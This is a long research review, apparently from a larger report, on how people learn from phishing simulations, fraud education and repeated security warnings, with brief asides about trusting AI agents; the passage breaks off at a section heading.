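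*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in the records of 17 phishing simulations that a university ran on 19,341 staff between 2016 and 2020. Staff who clicked on one email had a 20% chance of clicking on the next, compared with 9% for those who hadn't clicked. Much of this gap exists because some people are consistently more likely to click. After adjusting for this, the paper estimates that a click and the lesson that followed raised the chance of clicking next time by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points.

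They suggest that people learn that clicking is harmless, because it only brings up a friendly page. People who spent at least 20 seconds on the page were slightly more likely to click again than those who left within ten. The increase was about 11 points when the next email used the same persuasive tactics, such as urgency or authority, and 4 points when it used none.

The increase almost disappeared after pages that addressed the emotions or mental shortcuts the email had exploited and urged people to report such emails. But the university did not assign the pages at random, and it used the emotional explanation only with emails that appealed to curiosity. Everyone who clicked saw a lesson, so researchers cannot use the records to separate the effect of the lesson from that of the click.

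### Reminders and forgetting

Embedded training informs people, but also reminds them that phishing exists and that their employer is watching. Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these effects in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, a study at a company with about 60,000 employees. They sent three simulated phishing emails over six weeks to 4,554 people in nine randomly assigned groups.

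One group saw a training page as soon as they submitted a password, and another received a link to it by email the next morning. A third group got only an email warning that a second failure would lead to a compulsory course. The company told the control group nothing. The table covers people who submitted a password at least once, between 127 and 151 in each group.

| What happened after a failure | Submitted a password on two emails | On all three emails |
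|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Immediate training page | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Training page by email the next morning | 13.7% | 0% |
| Warning of a compulsory course | 14.0% | 1.5% |

All three measures worked better than telling people nothing, and the warning worked at least as well as the immediate lesson. The numbers are small, since the 7.9% in the control group is only ten people. Requiring people who had failed twice to take the course did not detectably improve results further, but few people had failed that often.

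The researchers also interviewed 25 employees, 20 of whom had failed at least two tests. Almost none had read the training page. Those who had read it felt they already knew the signs of phishing, and several blamed their mistakes on how much email they had to get through. They valued the tests mainly as a reminder to stay alert. Lain and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from this reminder rather than from the training content.

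The trial supports the second half of that conclusion better than the first. The warning email also went to the employee's manager and threatened a consequence, so it was more than a reminder. Employees may have become more careful because their manager knew.

If training mostly raises alertness, its effects should fade quickly. Ho and colleagues cite several studies in which people scored higher on security quizzes right after training, but four to five months later scored no better than before it. In Zhang (2018), the improvement disappeared after one month. These studies measured knowledge, which may last longer or shorter than careful behaviour. Lain and colleagues cite an estimate that the protective effect of simulated phishing emails lasts 10 to 30 days.

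Embedded training gives lessons too rarely to keep up with forgetting this fast. In the Californian trial, people received a lesson about every eight months on average. Even a lesson that worked perfectly for a month would leave them unprotected for most of the year. Sending more tests would bring more lessons but take more of everyone's time. Hydari and colleagues also warn that more tests with poor lessons could make people more likely to click.

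### Why the trials disagree

If training acts as a reminder that wears off, that would explain part of the disagreement, because the trials left very different gaps between emails. In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) studied 12,511 employees of an American financial technology firm. One group took a course of videos with a quiz, a second also did interactive exercises, and a control group took no course until after the study. Rozema and Davis then waited up to three months before sending each person a single simulated phishing email.

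| Trial | Gap between emails | Difference that training made |
|---|---|---|
| Lain and colleagues, 4,554 employees | At least two weeks | Fewer repeated password submissions |
| Ho and colleagues | About a month | 1.7 points fewer clicks |
| Lain and colleagues, 14,733 employees | About two months | 0.9 points more clicks |
| Rozema and Davis | One email, up to three months after the course | None detected |

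The benefit shrinks as the gap grows, but four trials are too few to establish a trend, and they differed in other ways, such as whether they counted clicks or passwords. Forgetting cannot explain why training increased clicks in the 15-month trial, because people who forgot the lesson would only return to where they started. Something else, such as a false sense of security, must have played a part.

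The title of Rozema and Davis's paper is also stronger than their evidence. People who took a course clicked 10.5% of the time and the control group 9.8%. But the control group had only 462 people, because the firm needed nearly everyone to take its annual training, and that leaves a margin of error of almost three points either way. The result is compatible with a reduction like the 1.7 points in California or with a small increase.

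The trial's clearest result was that people clicked more often on emails that were harder to recognize as phishing. Security staff had rated each email beforehand on the Phish Scale, a method from the American standards agency NIST that counts the visible warning signs in an email and assesses how well its story fits the recipient's work. People clicked on 7.0% of the easy emails, 8.7% of the medium ones and 15.0% of the hard ones. A change in difficulty alone could therefore halve or double click rates, even if people had become no better or worse at spotting phishing.

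### Large improvements without a control group

Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025) report a much better result in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*. They followed more than 1,300 employees of 20 companies owned by one European group through 2024. Anyone who failed a test had to complete a short course before resuming normal work. The failure rate fell from 8.5% in January, before the training began, to an average of 4.2% in the last three months of the year.

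The compulsory course might explain the difference from the other trials, but the study had no untrained group to test this. It also used 31 different emails, whose success rates ranged from 0% to 36%, so a change in the mix could have produced much of the fall. During hiring periods, new employees made up less than 10% of the workforce but about a quarter of the failures. This is some evidence that training helps, but new employees also know less about what a normal email from the company looks like.

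About 70% of people who failed once did not fail again. Tóth and colleagues also credit this to the training, but chance alone could account for it. Employees received about ten emails each and fell for 5.1% of them. If everyone had a 5.1% chance of failing each time and nobody learned anything, 78% of the people who failed would have failed only once.

Companies that sell training claim even larger improvements. KnowBe4, which supplied the annual course in the Californian trial, publishes a yearly report on its customers. *Security awareness training can curb phishing* (Davison, 2026) reports that the latest edition covers 14.8 million users at 64,000 organisations. In Africa, the share of employees likely to fall for a phishing email dropped from 35.9% before training to 21.1% after 90 days and 7.4% after a year, a reduction of 79%.

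Davison's article mentions neither an untrained group nor any attempt to keep the emails equally difficult. Going by the results of the Californian trial, a company that tested its staff first with the vacation email and a year later with the password email would have recorded a 94% improvement without any training. The organisations with a year of results may also be those that took security most seriously, and they might have improved anyway. Employees may learn to recognise the vendor's tests without getting better at spotting real attacks.

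This evidence doesn't prove that KnowBe4's training fails, because its customers may run better programmes than the organisations in the trials, where most people closed the lesson within seconds. No large trial has yet tested a year of frequent, compulsory, interactive lessons against a proper control group. KnowBe4 is well placed to run one, because delaying training for a random 1% of its users, while sending them the same emails as everyone else, would give it a control group of 148,000 people.

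### Suspicion, discernment and what a click measures

The field trials record how people respond to simulated phishing but not to genuine email. Without a false-alarm rate, researchers cannot tell whether a fall in clicks reflects greater sensitivity (d′) or only more suspicion.

Laboratory studies test people on both phishing and legitimate email, and Ho and colleagues note that people generally sort the two more accurately after training. The effect at work is less clear. A reminder might make people look more closely and get better at telling the two apart, or it might just make them ignore more messages. Simulated phishing emails also make phishing more common in the inbox. Because of the prevalence effect, that alone could lower click rates for as long as the tests continue, without teaching any lasting skill.

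Not clicking is also poor evidence that someone spotted the fraud. At the university that Hydari and colleagues studied, staff opened only about 35% of the simulated emails in the campaigns that tracked opening, so most of the emails that drew no click had never been opened. Some people do click a link, but only to inspect the site, and leave without typing anything, so a click does not always lead to harm.

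Reporting is better evidence of detection, because someone has to notice the email and act. It can also improve when clicking does not. In the university's records, clicking and seeing a lesson raised the chance of reporting the next email by 0.8 percentage points, but also raised the chance of clicking again. *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing* (Townsend, 2026) describes an analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks that supports measuring leaked credentials and reports as well as clicks.

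### Warning banners and collective detection

The 15-month trial also tested two measures that worked much better than its training page. One was a banner above the email warning that it looked suspicious. The company randomly gave a third of the employees a short banner, a third a longer one that listed the reasons for suspicion, and a third none. Employees clicked on about 10% of simulated emails without a banner, 3.6% with the short one and 3.3% with the long one. The click rates for the two banners did not differ significantly, so listing the reasons added little or nothing.

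Banners cut clicks by about two-thirds without requiring anyone to remember a lesson. However, the test favored the banners because the company put them only on simulated phishing emails. A real filter would also flag some genuine emails, and people who often saw the banner on harmless messages might start to ignore it.

The other measure was a button for reporting suspicious emails. Employees reported only about 9% of the simulated emails, but one early report can be enough for a security team to block the message for everyone. About 10% of the reports arrived within five minutes of delivery, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimate that if an attack reached 100 people in a company of 1,000, between 8 and 25 would report it, and the first report would probably arrive within five minutes. Reporting did not decline over the 15 months.

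Many of the reports were mistaken. Of the 7,191 that concerned real emails, 3,531 were about harmless messages and 2,371 were about spam or unwanted newsletters. Software sorted most of them, leaving staff with about 1.5 emails a day to check by hand. In the last five months, the reports exposed 252 phishing campaigns comprising 28,830 emails. A false alarm does little harm when it only sends an email for a second check, so employees could help detect phishing without being very discerning.

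Rozema and Davis found that the first report came before the first click for only about half of the 17 simulated emails that people had both clicked and reported. Half of all reports arrived within 21 minutes. The courses did not significantly increase the share of people who reported, which was 9.7% among those who took one and 8.9% in the control group.

Ho and colleagues think organisations would probably get more for their money from technical protection, such as phishing-resistant logins, than from training. Reporting phishing emails depends on people, but it pools their experience, so they don't each have to learn from their own failures. Similarly, the combined records of 1,000 agent users could reveal a failure rate that none of them could see alone. Employees get this benefit from a security team that reads the reports and can act on them. People using personal accounts have to rely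 on their email provider, and some large providers use reports to train their filters.

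## What the public learns from scams and fraud education

Employees who fall for a simulated phishing email find out within seconds and lose nothing. Members of the public rarely get such practice. Nobody tells them whether they were right to ignore a suspicious message, and if they fall for one, they may not find out until their money has gone.

### How a scam builds trust

*ShieldUp!* (Roy, G and Mukherjee, 2025) divides a typical scam into a hook that gets the victim's attention, an interaction that wins their trust, and a closure in which they lose money or information. In an advance-fee scam, the hook is a prize, loan or inheritance that the victim can supposedly collect after paying a charge. In a romance scam, the interaction may be months of affectionate messages before the first request for money.

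Impersonation scams can move much faster. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026), some of the costliest start with a fake security alert, often in a bank's name, and persuade people to move their money to "protect" it. PaymentsJournal's *FTC Reports Record Fraud Losses, Warns of Bank Imposter Scams* adds that the first criminal often transfers the victim to a second one, who poses as a government agent and repeats the warning. To the victim, this can seem like an independent second opinion.

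Cryptocurrency investment scams caused the largest losses in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Scammers make contact through social media, texts or dating apps, move the conversation to a messaging service and introduce the victim to a group of supposed experts. The victim sends money to a fake trading platform, which displays fake profits. Some scammers let victims withdraw part of these profits to encourage them to invest more, according to Fox 26 Houston's *Operation Level Up*.

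A small withdrawal is a sensible way to test an investment, so a scammer benefits from letting it succeed. In the Beta model of trust, someone who starts at 50% and then sees ten days of gains and one successful withdrawal reaches 92%, even though the scammer staged all of that evidence. The bus driver faces a milder version of this problem whenever his only evidence that a task went well is his agent's own report.

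Victims usually get their first accurate feedback when they try to withdraw everything and can't. Even then, the scammer offers an explanation, such as unpaid taxes or fees, and asks for more money. Someone outside the scam can warn them earlier. In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, 78% of whom did not know they were being scammed. It estimates that its warnings saved them $226 million, or about $60,000 each.

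### Whether victims learn

Criminals often return to people they have already defrauded. In a recovery scam, they offer to get the lost money back, sometimes posing as FBI staff. The FBI received 10,516 complaints about recovery scams in 2025, with losses of $1.4 billion, though that sum may include money lost in the original scams.

Repeat victims would be common even if most people learned from being scammed, so their existence doesn't show that victims learn nothing. Suppose 10% of people have a 20% chance of falling for a scam each year, perhaps because they are lonely or have poor judgment about money, and everyone else has a 1% chance. If nobody learns, 14% of this year's victims will fall for another scam next year, compared with 2.6% of other people. If falling for a scam instead halves a person's risk, past victims would still have a 7% chance, more than two and a half times the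 rate for other people.

Past victims may also face more scam attempts, because criminals seek them out. To find out whether victims learn, researchers would have to compare them with similar people who had not lost money and show both groups the same scams.

A study listed in the FINRA Foundation's investor protection research found that people who didn't already know about a scam were more likely to respond and lose money. So were lonely people and those who thought the organisation seemed official. Victims learn about at least one scam, but they may be just as lonely afterwards, or lonelier.

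### Why official figures do not measure learning

Reported losses have risen steeply. The FBI received just over a million complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion, 26% more than in 2024. People filed 3 million fraud reports with the FTC in 2025 and reported losing $15.9 billion, nearly 430% more than in 2020, according to the agency's testimony to Congress, *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026). The FTC's database includes reports from the FBI's complaint centre, so the two totals cannot be added together.

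These figures don't show that the public is getting worse at spotting scams. The FTC attributes the rise in losses largely to a sharp increase in the number of people who lost $100,000 or more, so the total could grow even if fewer people fell for scams. The agencies also don't know how many scam attempts people ignored.

Most fraud victims never complain to the authorities. The FTC cites a study in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. If that share rose to 6%, complaints would increase by a quarter even if the amount of fraud stayed the same. Allowing for unreported cases, the FTC estimates that fraud may have cost Americans as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, about 16 times the reported losses.

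Complaints can also increase because people have become better at recognising scams. PaymentsJournal, citing the FTC, reports that about 80% of the roughly one million people who reported an imposter scam had lost no money.

Complaint counts can be a misleading measure of how well people spot phishing. Phishing and spoofing complaints to the FBI fell from 298,878 in 2023 to 191,561 in 2025, while those from people aged 60 and over rose from 2,856 to 48,064. A change in who complains, or in how the FBI classifies complaints, is a more likely explanation than older people becoming 17 times worse at spotting phishing while everyone else improved.

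### A three-minute lesson

Experiments give better evidence because researchers can show everyone the same scams. *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?* (Burke, Kieffer and colleagues, 2021) tested a short lesson on 1,976 adults from a representative American panel. One group watched a three-minute video, another read the same material, and a control group got no lesson. The lesson described five tricks fraudsters use: promising huge returns, posing as experts, claiming that many others have invested, creating urgency, and offering gifts so that people feel obliged.

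Participants then saw two fraudulent investment pitches and a legitimate one, and rated from 1 to 10 how likely they would be to invest in each. Three months later, half of those who had received a lesson got the other version of it as a reminder. Everyone was invited to take another test after six months, and 90% did.

| Average willingness to invest | Fraudulent pitches | Legitimate pitches |
|---|---|---|
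| Immediately: no lesson | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Immediately: text | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Immediately: video | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| After six months: no lesson | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| After six months: one lesson | 5.6–5.7 | 4.5–4.8 |
| After six months: lesson and reminder | 5.2 | 4.6 |

At first, the lesson made people slightly warier of the legitimate investment but much less interested in the frauds. Six months later, the lesson alone had no detectable effect. People who had also received the reminder were still less interested in the frauds than the control group, though the difference was only about a quarter of its original size, and they were no less interested in legitimate investments.

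Burke and colleagues conclude that repeated lessons can keep people protected. But the reminder group had seen a lesson more recently, three months before the test instead of six, so the benefit may have come from the shorter gap rather than the repetition. Even this group was more willing to invest in the frauds than in the legitimate products. The choices were also hypothetical, with no scammer applying pressure.

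The third of participants with the lowest scores on tests of cognitive ability most needed help but gained the least. For them, the lesson and reminder together had no detectable effect after six months. Those in this group who had only read the text thought they were less likely to lose money on the frauds than people who had received no lesson.

Warnings about a specific scam may help people who have already been scammed. Burke and colleagues describe an experiment by Scheibe and colleagues (2014), who phoned past victims to warn them about particular scams. Two to four weeks later, the victims were more resistant to telemarketing fraud, especially if the caller used the scheme they had been warned about.

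### Distrust of genuine messages

In Burke's trial, people got better at telling frauds from legitimate offers, at least for a while. A trial in Kenya was less encouraging. In *Can you spot a scam?*, Kubilay, Raiber and colleagues (2023) asked 1,000 people to classify 12 text messages as scams or genuine. After the first six, a random half spent about a minute reading the kind of advice that banks and phone companies give, such as to look out for spelling mistakes, unknown senders, shortened links and requests for PINs.

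The advice helped people catch more scams, but it also made them reject more genuine messages. Their overall score did not significantly improve, though the advice made them more confident. Paying people for correct answers made no difference, so lack of effort probably doesn't explain the result.

Two-thirds of the messages in the test were scams. If the overall score stayed level, the share of genuine messages that people rejected must have risen by two percentage points for every one-point rise in the share of scams they caught. The same change would make people less accurate in an inbox where most messages are genuine.

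Companies may be partly to blame. Kubilay and colleagues found suggestive evidence that people were more likely to reject genuine messages that contained a feature the advice warned about. If a bank tells customers to distrust shortened links and then sends them one, they learn to ignore either the bank's advice or its messages.

Roy and colleagues tested a different approach called inoculation, which shows people a weakened form of a trick and explains how it works before they meet the real thing. They randomly assigned 3,000 people in India to play a 15-minute scam game, spend ten minutes on ordinary awareness videos and safety tips, or play an unrelated game. In the scam game, players chose how to respond to fraudsters, then saw an explanation of the tactics. Everyone took a test with five scams and five genuine offers before and after their activity.

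Players of the scam game improved more at spotting scams than either of the other groups. The players and the people who saw the awareness material also became warier of some genuine offers, such as cashback rewards. After 21 days, the players were still better at spotting scams than before the game, but they were no longer warier of those offers. If that result is reliable, their gain in sensitivity (d′) outlasted their shift in response bias (c).

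However, Roy and colleagues did not retest the people who had played the unrelated game, so some of the lasting improvement could come from taking nearly the same test three times. They also based the game and the test on the same 31 victims' stories, so the test is a poor guide to how players would handle an unfamiliar scam.

Fraud education can also increase trust. *Navigating the Rise in Non-Institutional Digital Fraud* (Byrne, Putman and colleagues, 2024) reports a laboratory experiment with small businesses in Nigeria. Timely lessons raised participants' trust in digital financial services and their likelihood of using them in future. People who feel able to recognise fraud may be more willing to use the genuine service.

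### Why crude scams teach so little

Many people have received an email from a supposed Nigerian official who needs help moving a fortune abroad. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) explains why scammers might prefer this story to a more believable one. Sending emails costs almost nothing, but corresponding with the people who reply takes time, which is wasted on anyone who later becomes suspicious. An absurd story puts off nearly everyone except the people most likely to pay.

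Popular Science's *Those Nigerian Scam Emails Spin an Outrageous Yarn for a Reason* (2012) quotes Herley's prediction that a less outlandish email would find more victims but make less money. The table illustrates this with invented numbers, assuming each victim pays $2,000.

| | Absurd email | Believable email |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 100 | 1,000 |
| People who eventually pay | 6 | 8 |
| Profit if each reply costs $20 to pursue | $10,000 | −$4,000 |
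| Profit if each reply costs $1 to pursue | $11,900 | $15,000 |

Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley had no data on which emails succeed. Beginners may copy an easy, familiar format and make little money from it, while more skilled scammers profit from better stories.

If Herley is right, most people practise only on scams that were never meant to fool them. They delete the absurd emails and may conclude that scams are easy to spot. Scammers concentrate on the people who reply, some of whom learn only by losing their savings.

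Herley's model also implies that education can protect people who haven't learned anything. As potential victims become rarer, scammers waste more time on people who won't pay, so they can profitably pursue only a much smaller share of the remaining victims. But this protection depends on conversations being expensive for scammers, and AI can make them cheap. In the table, cutting the cost of a reply from $20 to $1 makes the believable email more profitable than the absurd one.

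### AI-written scams and outdated cues

The FBI reports that scammers already use AI to quickly generate thousands of conversations that each look different to the target. They also clone voices and make videos of celebrities endorsing investments. In 2025, 22,364 complaints mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million.

The average loss in complaints that mentioned AI was about $40,000, almost twice the average for all complaints. Much of the gap is due to investment scams, which tend to be expensive and account for most of the losses linked to AI. For investment scams alone, the average loss was $145,000 in complaints that mentioned AI and $118,500 overall. Even that comparison doesn't show that AI makes scams more persuasive, since many victims never realise a scammer used it. A direct test would randomly assign people to receive scams written by AI or by humans and compare how often people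 fell for each kind.

AI weakens some of the cues that fraud education has relied on. Suppose 40% of scams and 2% of genuine messages contain a spelling mistake. Seeing a mistake then multiplies the odds that a message is a scam by 20. If scammers use AI to correct their writing and only 4% of scams still contain mistakes, seeing one only doubles the odds. Someone who learned to look for spelling mistakes may also find a well-written scam reassuring.

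Advice about what a message asks for should stay useful longer than advice about spelling mistakes, because scammers can fix the mistakes but still need victims to hand over money or information. In June 2026 the FTC and its partners ran a 12-day campaign called Never Ever, about things that governments and businesses never do. For example, the FTC will never tell anyone to transfer money. If the campaign's effects fade as quickly as those of Burke's single lesson, little will remain by the end of the year.

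Delegated software complicates even simple safety advice. The tips that Roy and colleagues gave their comparison group included never sharing passwords or card numbers, even with family, and not saving card details on websites or devices. An agent that shops or pays bills needs access to the user's accounts and often asks for these credentials. The user has to give up a simple rule that protects against many scams and judge which software deserves an exception.

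## How people learn to ignore warnings and permission requests

Phones ask for permission before they give an app access to the camera or contacts, and browsers show a warning before they open a site that may be dangerous. These messages protect only people who stop to think about them, but most people have dismissed many similar messages without visible harm.

### Three reasons for clicking through

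One reason people ignore warnings is habituation, a weakening response to a repeated signal. It happens automatically, and biologists have found it in every organism they have studied, including single-celled ones. Vance, Kirwan and colleagues therefore argue in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (2017) that people who overlook a familiar warning are not being deliberately careless.

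Fatigue is a general loss of attention after long effort, and it affects unfamiliar messages as much as familiar ones. Habituation is a weaker response to a message that someone has seen many times, though security researchers often call it "warning fatigue". People may also ignore a warning because they have read it, understood it and decided that it is probably wrong. Fatigue, habituation and disbelief call for different remedies.

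| Why someone ignores a warning | What should restore the response |
|---|---|
| Habituation | A break from the warning, or a change in its appearance |
| Fatigue | A break from the task |
| A reasoned decision | Evidence that the warning is usually right |

Habituation to warnings typically begins when a person dismisses a warning and nothing bad seems to happen. The next time the warning appears, the brain matches it to its memory of the first one, and the person looks at it less closely. Eventually the person responds the same way to other messages that look similar.

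*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reviews evidence for the later steps. In a 2013 experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, people saw the same dialog box many times in quick succession. When its text changed, only 14% noticed immediately. Krol and colleagues (2012) found that 81% of participants ignored a warning about a download, and 56% of those blamed their daily exposure to warnings in general. Other researchers saw people remember their answer to one warning and give it again to a new one, even when the risk was different.

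### A week of warnings in a brain scanner

Most early studies of habituation lasted a single session, so they couldn't show whether attention recovers overnight. Vance and colleagues scanned the brains of 15 people, aged 19 to 29, on five consecutive days while a camera tracked their eyes. Each day, participants saw each of 40 security warnings four times, mixed with 100 images of ordinary software, and rated how serious each warning was. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the rest changed with each showing by gaining a symbol or a red background, or by jiggling or zooming as they appeared.

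Activity in the brain's visual areas fell as warnings were repeated, with a sharp drop by the second showing. To rule out fatigue, the researchers included new images of ordinary software every day and compared responses to the new and repeated images. The eye tracker also recorded a decline. Participants' eyes came to rest on a warning an average of 9.1 times in the three seconds it was visible on the first day, and 7.4 times on the fifth.

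Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline. Changing a warning's appearance slowed habituation but didn't prevent it. Within a day, the number of eye fixations fell about a third more slowly for changing warnings than for fixed ones.

The experiment shows how quickly attention can weaken, but its participants saw 160 warnings in 15 minutes while lying in a scanner, which is unlike ordinary computer use. People who recognise a warning and already know what to do can also pay less attention to it and still obey it.

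### Three weeks of permission requests

Vance and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on people's own phones. They built an Android app store and asked students to download, install and rank three apps from it every weekday for three weeks. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app required. The researchers told students to reject any app that required one of four dangerous permissions: charging purchases to the user's credit card, deleting photos, recording from the microphone at any time or selling browsing data. They tested students on this list before the experiment started.

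The students believed the store had no connection to the researchers. The researchers warned them that they might lose course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps. The analysis covers 102 students, who saw an average of 4.7 permission requests a day. The requests always had the same design for 55 of them, while the other 47 saw the design change each time among 16 variations, half of them animated.

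| Dangerous apps that students rejected | At the start | After three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Requests with a fixed design | 87% | 55% |
| Requests with a changing design | 87% | 76% |
| All students | 87% | 64% |

Each additional request lowered a student's odds of rejecting a dangerous app by about 2.7% with the fixed design and 1.2% with the changing one. Students were more likely to reject a dangerous app after a break of at least a day, though the estimate of this effect is imprecise.

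Another possible explanation besides habituation is that students concluded the requests were harmless, because nothing bad happened when they installed dangerous apps. Vance and colleagues reply that nothing bad happened to either group, yet the group with the changing design remained much more careful. Rejections fell by 32 points with the fixed design and 11 with the changing one, so changing the design prevented about two-thirds of the decline. Learning that nothing bad happens cannot easily explain that two-thirds, but it could explain some of the remaining decline.

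The changing design may also lose its advantage over a longer period. Three weeks is a short time compared with how long people keep a phone, and by the end the students had seen only about 70 requests.

### Permission requests on real phones

Unlike the students, most phone users don't know which permissions are dangerous and have no reason to look for them. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and observed 25 others in a laboratory. At the time, Android listed all of an app's permissions before installation, and users had to accept the whole list or do without the app. In both studies, 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions when installing an app. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed.

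These figures suggest that some people don't understand what is on a list even before habituation leads them to ignore it. New designs can make people look at the list again, but they will not help those who don't understand it.

Since 2015, Android has let apps ask for sensitive permissions one at a time, when they first need them. A map app, for example, might ask for the user's location when the user looks up a route. In *Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs*, Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues (2017) followed 157 people for six weeks and asked for their reasons immediately after they answered such requests. Participants granted 84% of the requests. Whether they granted or denied a request, they often based their answer on whether they expected the app to need the permission, which suggests that many were thinking about the request. They were comfortable with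 about 90% of the permissions they granted, so they may have granted roughly one in ten reluctantly.

Asking at the time of use lets people compare the request with what they are trying to do, which the old list didn't allow. But the studies measured different things, so they cannot show how much the timing improved people's decisions. Separate requests also interrupt people more, often several times in a row when they first open an app. And the comparison helps only when users can tell what the software needs. A torch app that asks for contacts is obviously suspicious, but an agent that books travel might have a legitimate use for almost anything in the user's inbox.

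### Browser warnings in the laboratory and in daily life

The largest body of evidence concerns browser warnings. Some warn about sites that spread malicious software or imitate other sites to steal passwords. Others concern certificates, the digital documents that browsers use to check a site's identity before setting up an encrypted connection. If the check fails, a criminal may be intercepting the connection, but more often the site's owner has made a mistake or let the certificate expire, and the browser usually can't distinguish these cases.

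Early laboratory results were discouraging. For *Crying Wolf* (2009), Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues showed certificate warnings to 100 people who were looking up information online. When the warning appeared on their bank's site, 90% of Firefox 2 and Internet Explorer 7 users continued anyway, compared with 55% of Firefox 3 users, who saw a more elaborate warning. On a library site, the rates were 5 to 10 percentage points higher.

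People may take more risks in a laboratory, however. When other researchers repeated the experiment, over 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to continue, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) avoided this problem by analysing more than 25 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox users saw during normal browsing. It measured the click-through rate, the share of warnings that users override.

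| Click-through rate | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate problem | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Users heeded most warnings of every kind except Chrome's certificate warnings. They were more likely to override certificate warnings, many of which were false alarms, than warnings about malicious software and phishing, which were almost always correct.

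Technical skill did not reliably make people more careful. Firefox users on Linux, an operating system popular with programmers, overrode 34.8% of phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for those on Windows, although Linux offers no extra protection against phishing. But Linux users overrode Chrome's warnings about malicious software less often than Windows users did.

Part of the gap between the browsers' click-through rates comes from how often they repeated warnings. Firefox remembered a user's decision to trust a faulty certificate, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of someone who leaves one faulty site and visits another nine times. The same behaviour produces a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Chrome also blocked access to some important sites when their certificates failed, which removed warnings that users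 would probably have heeded.

Chrome's data also contain a possible sign of habituation. The most common certificate problem, an issuer that the browser did not recognise, accounted for 56% of the warnings, and users overrode 82% of them. They overrode only 57% of the rarer warnings about expired certificates, and the median override took 2.7 seconds, compared with 1.7 seconds for the common problem. But users may have had good reasons to treat the two warnings differently. A site with an unrecognised issuer triggers the warning on every visit, so regular visitors may know that it is harmless, whereas an expired certificate can surprise visitors to a site that used to work.

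### When the design changes but the danger does not

In *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning* (Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues, 2014), Chrome's developers tested how much of the gap between Chrome's and Firefox's click-through rates was due to the design of the warning. They showed a copy of Firefox's certificate warning to some Chrome users, chosen at random, and the click-through rate fell from 67.9% to 56.1%. After allowing for Firefox's extra confirmation box, they estimated that design accounted for between a third and a half of the gap.

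Several details of warning design had little effect. Adding a picture of a policeman to Chrome's warning did not reduce overrides, and a picture of a criminal reduced them by only 1.4 percentage points. Requiring a second click also stopped few people, since 98% of those who made the first click made the second.

A more thorough redesign worked much better. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) tested a warning that used simpler language, made the safe option a bright blue button and hid the option to continue behind a link labelled "Advanced". In a randomised test, users heeded 58% of the new warnings, compared with 31% of the old ones. When the new wording appeared in the old layout, they heeded only 32%, so nearly all of the improvement came from the layout.

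When Chrome released the new warning to everyone, the share rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% several months later, so novelty doesn't seem to explain the improvement. Most users saw at most one certificate warning a month. At that rate, a user would need nearly six years to see as many as the students with the app store saw in three weeks.

People obeyed the new warning without understanding it much better. The researchers asked whether ignoring it while checking email might lead to malicious software on the computer or to a hacker reading the email. Only 49% chose the hacker, the right answer, which was up from 38% with the old wording but no better than guessing. Asked what a hacker might see if they ignored the warning on a bank's site, only 18% chose bank statements, while 65% chose everything on the list, including documents on their computer.

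In signal detection terms, the redesign probably changed how readily people heed warnings (response bias, c) more than how well they tell real attacks from false alarms (sensitivity, d′). Chrome did not record which warnings concerned real attacks, so the data cannot confirm this. A shift in bias may be enough for certificate warnings, because users can usually give up on a site without losing much. The same shift would be less useful for requests that users should normally approve.

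### Reasons people give, and trust in familiar sites

Later research found no dominant cause, such as habituation, for the remaining overrides. *An experience sampling study of user reactions to browser warnings* (Reeder, Felt and colleagues, 2018) asked over 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users why they heeded or ignored real warnings as they encountered them. Their reasons varied widely with the situation, and the study concluded that further progress would depend on clearing up many smaller misunderstandings.

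This is good evidence about the reasons people are aware of, but it may underestimate habituation, because someone who clicks automatically may not know why and will still give a plausible reason when asked. Modern browser warnings are also infrequent, which is another reason to expect less habituation among browser users than among the students using the app store.

Trust in the site is one of the clearest influences on whether people ignore a warning. Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues analysed 3.9 million Chrome warnings about malicious software in *Your Reputation Precedes You* (2014). Users overrode 25.4% of them on sites they had visited before and 13.1% on new ones. In an accompanying survey, people thought the warning was probably a mistake if the site was well known, because such a site was unlikely to contain malicious software. They did not seem to realise that criminals can break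 into reputable sites and use them to infect visitors.

Past visits to a site are some evidence that it is safe, but a warning that is almost always right should outweigh them. Trusting past experience over such a warning is an easy mistake to make with an agent too. A user who has seen an agent complete 500 tasks may dismiss a warning that someone has tampered with it, although those tasks are little evidence of what happened this morning.

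Information from other people can make users more likely to heed warnings, even on familiar sites. In February 2013, criminals compromised an advertising network, and Chrome showed warnings on popular sites including YouTube. News outlets advised people to heed them. That day, the share of warnings that users clicked through fell from 15% to 8%.

### What browsers do now

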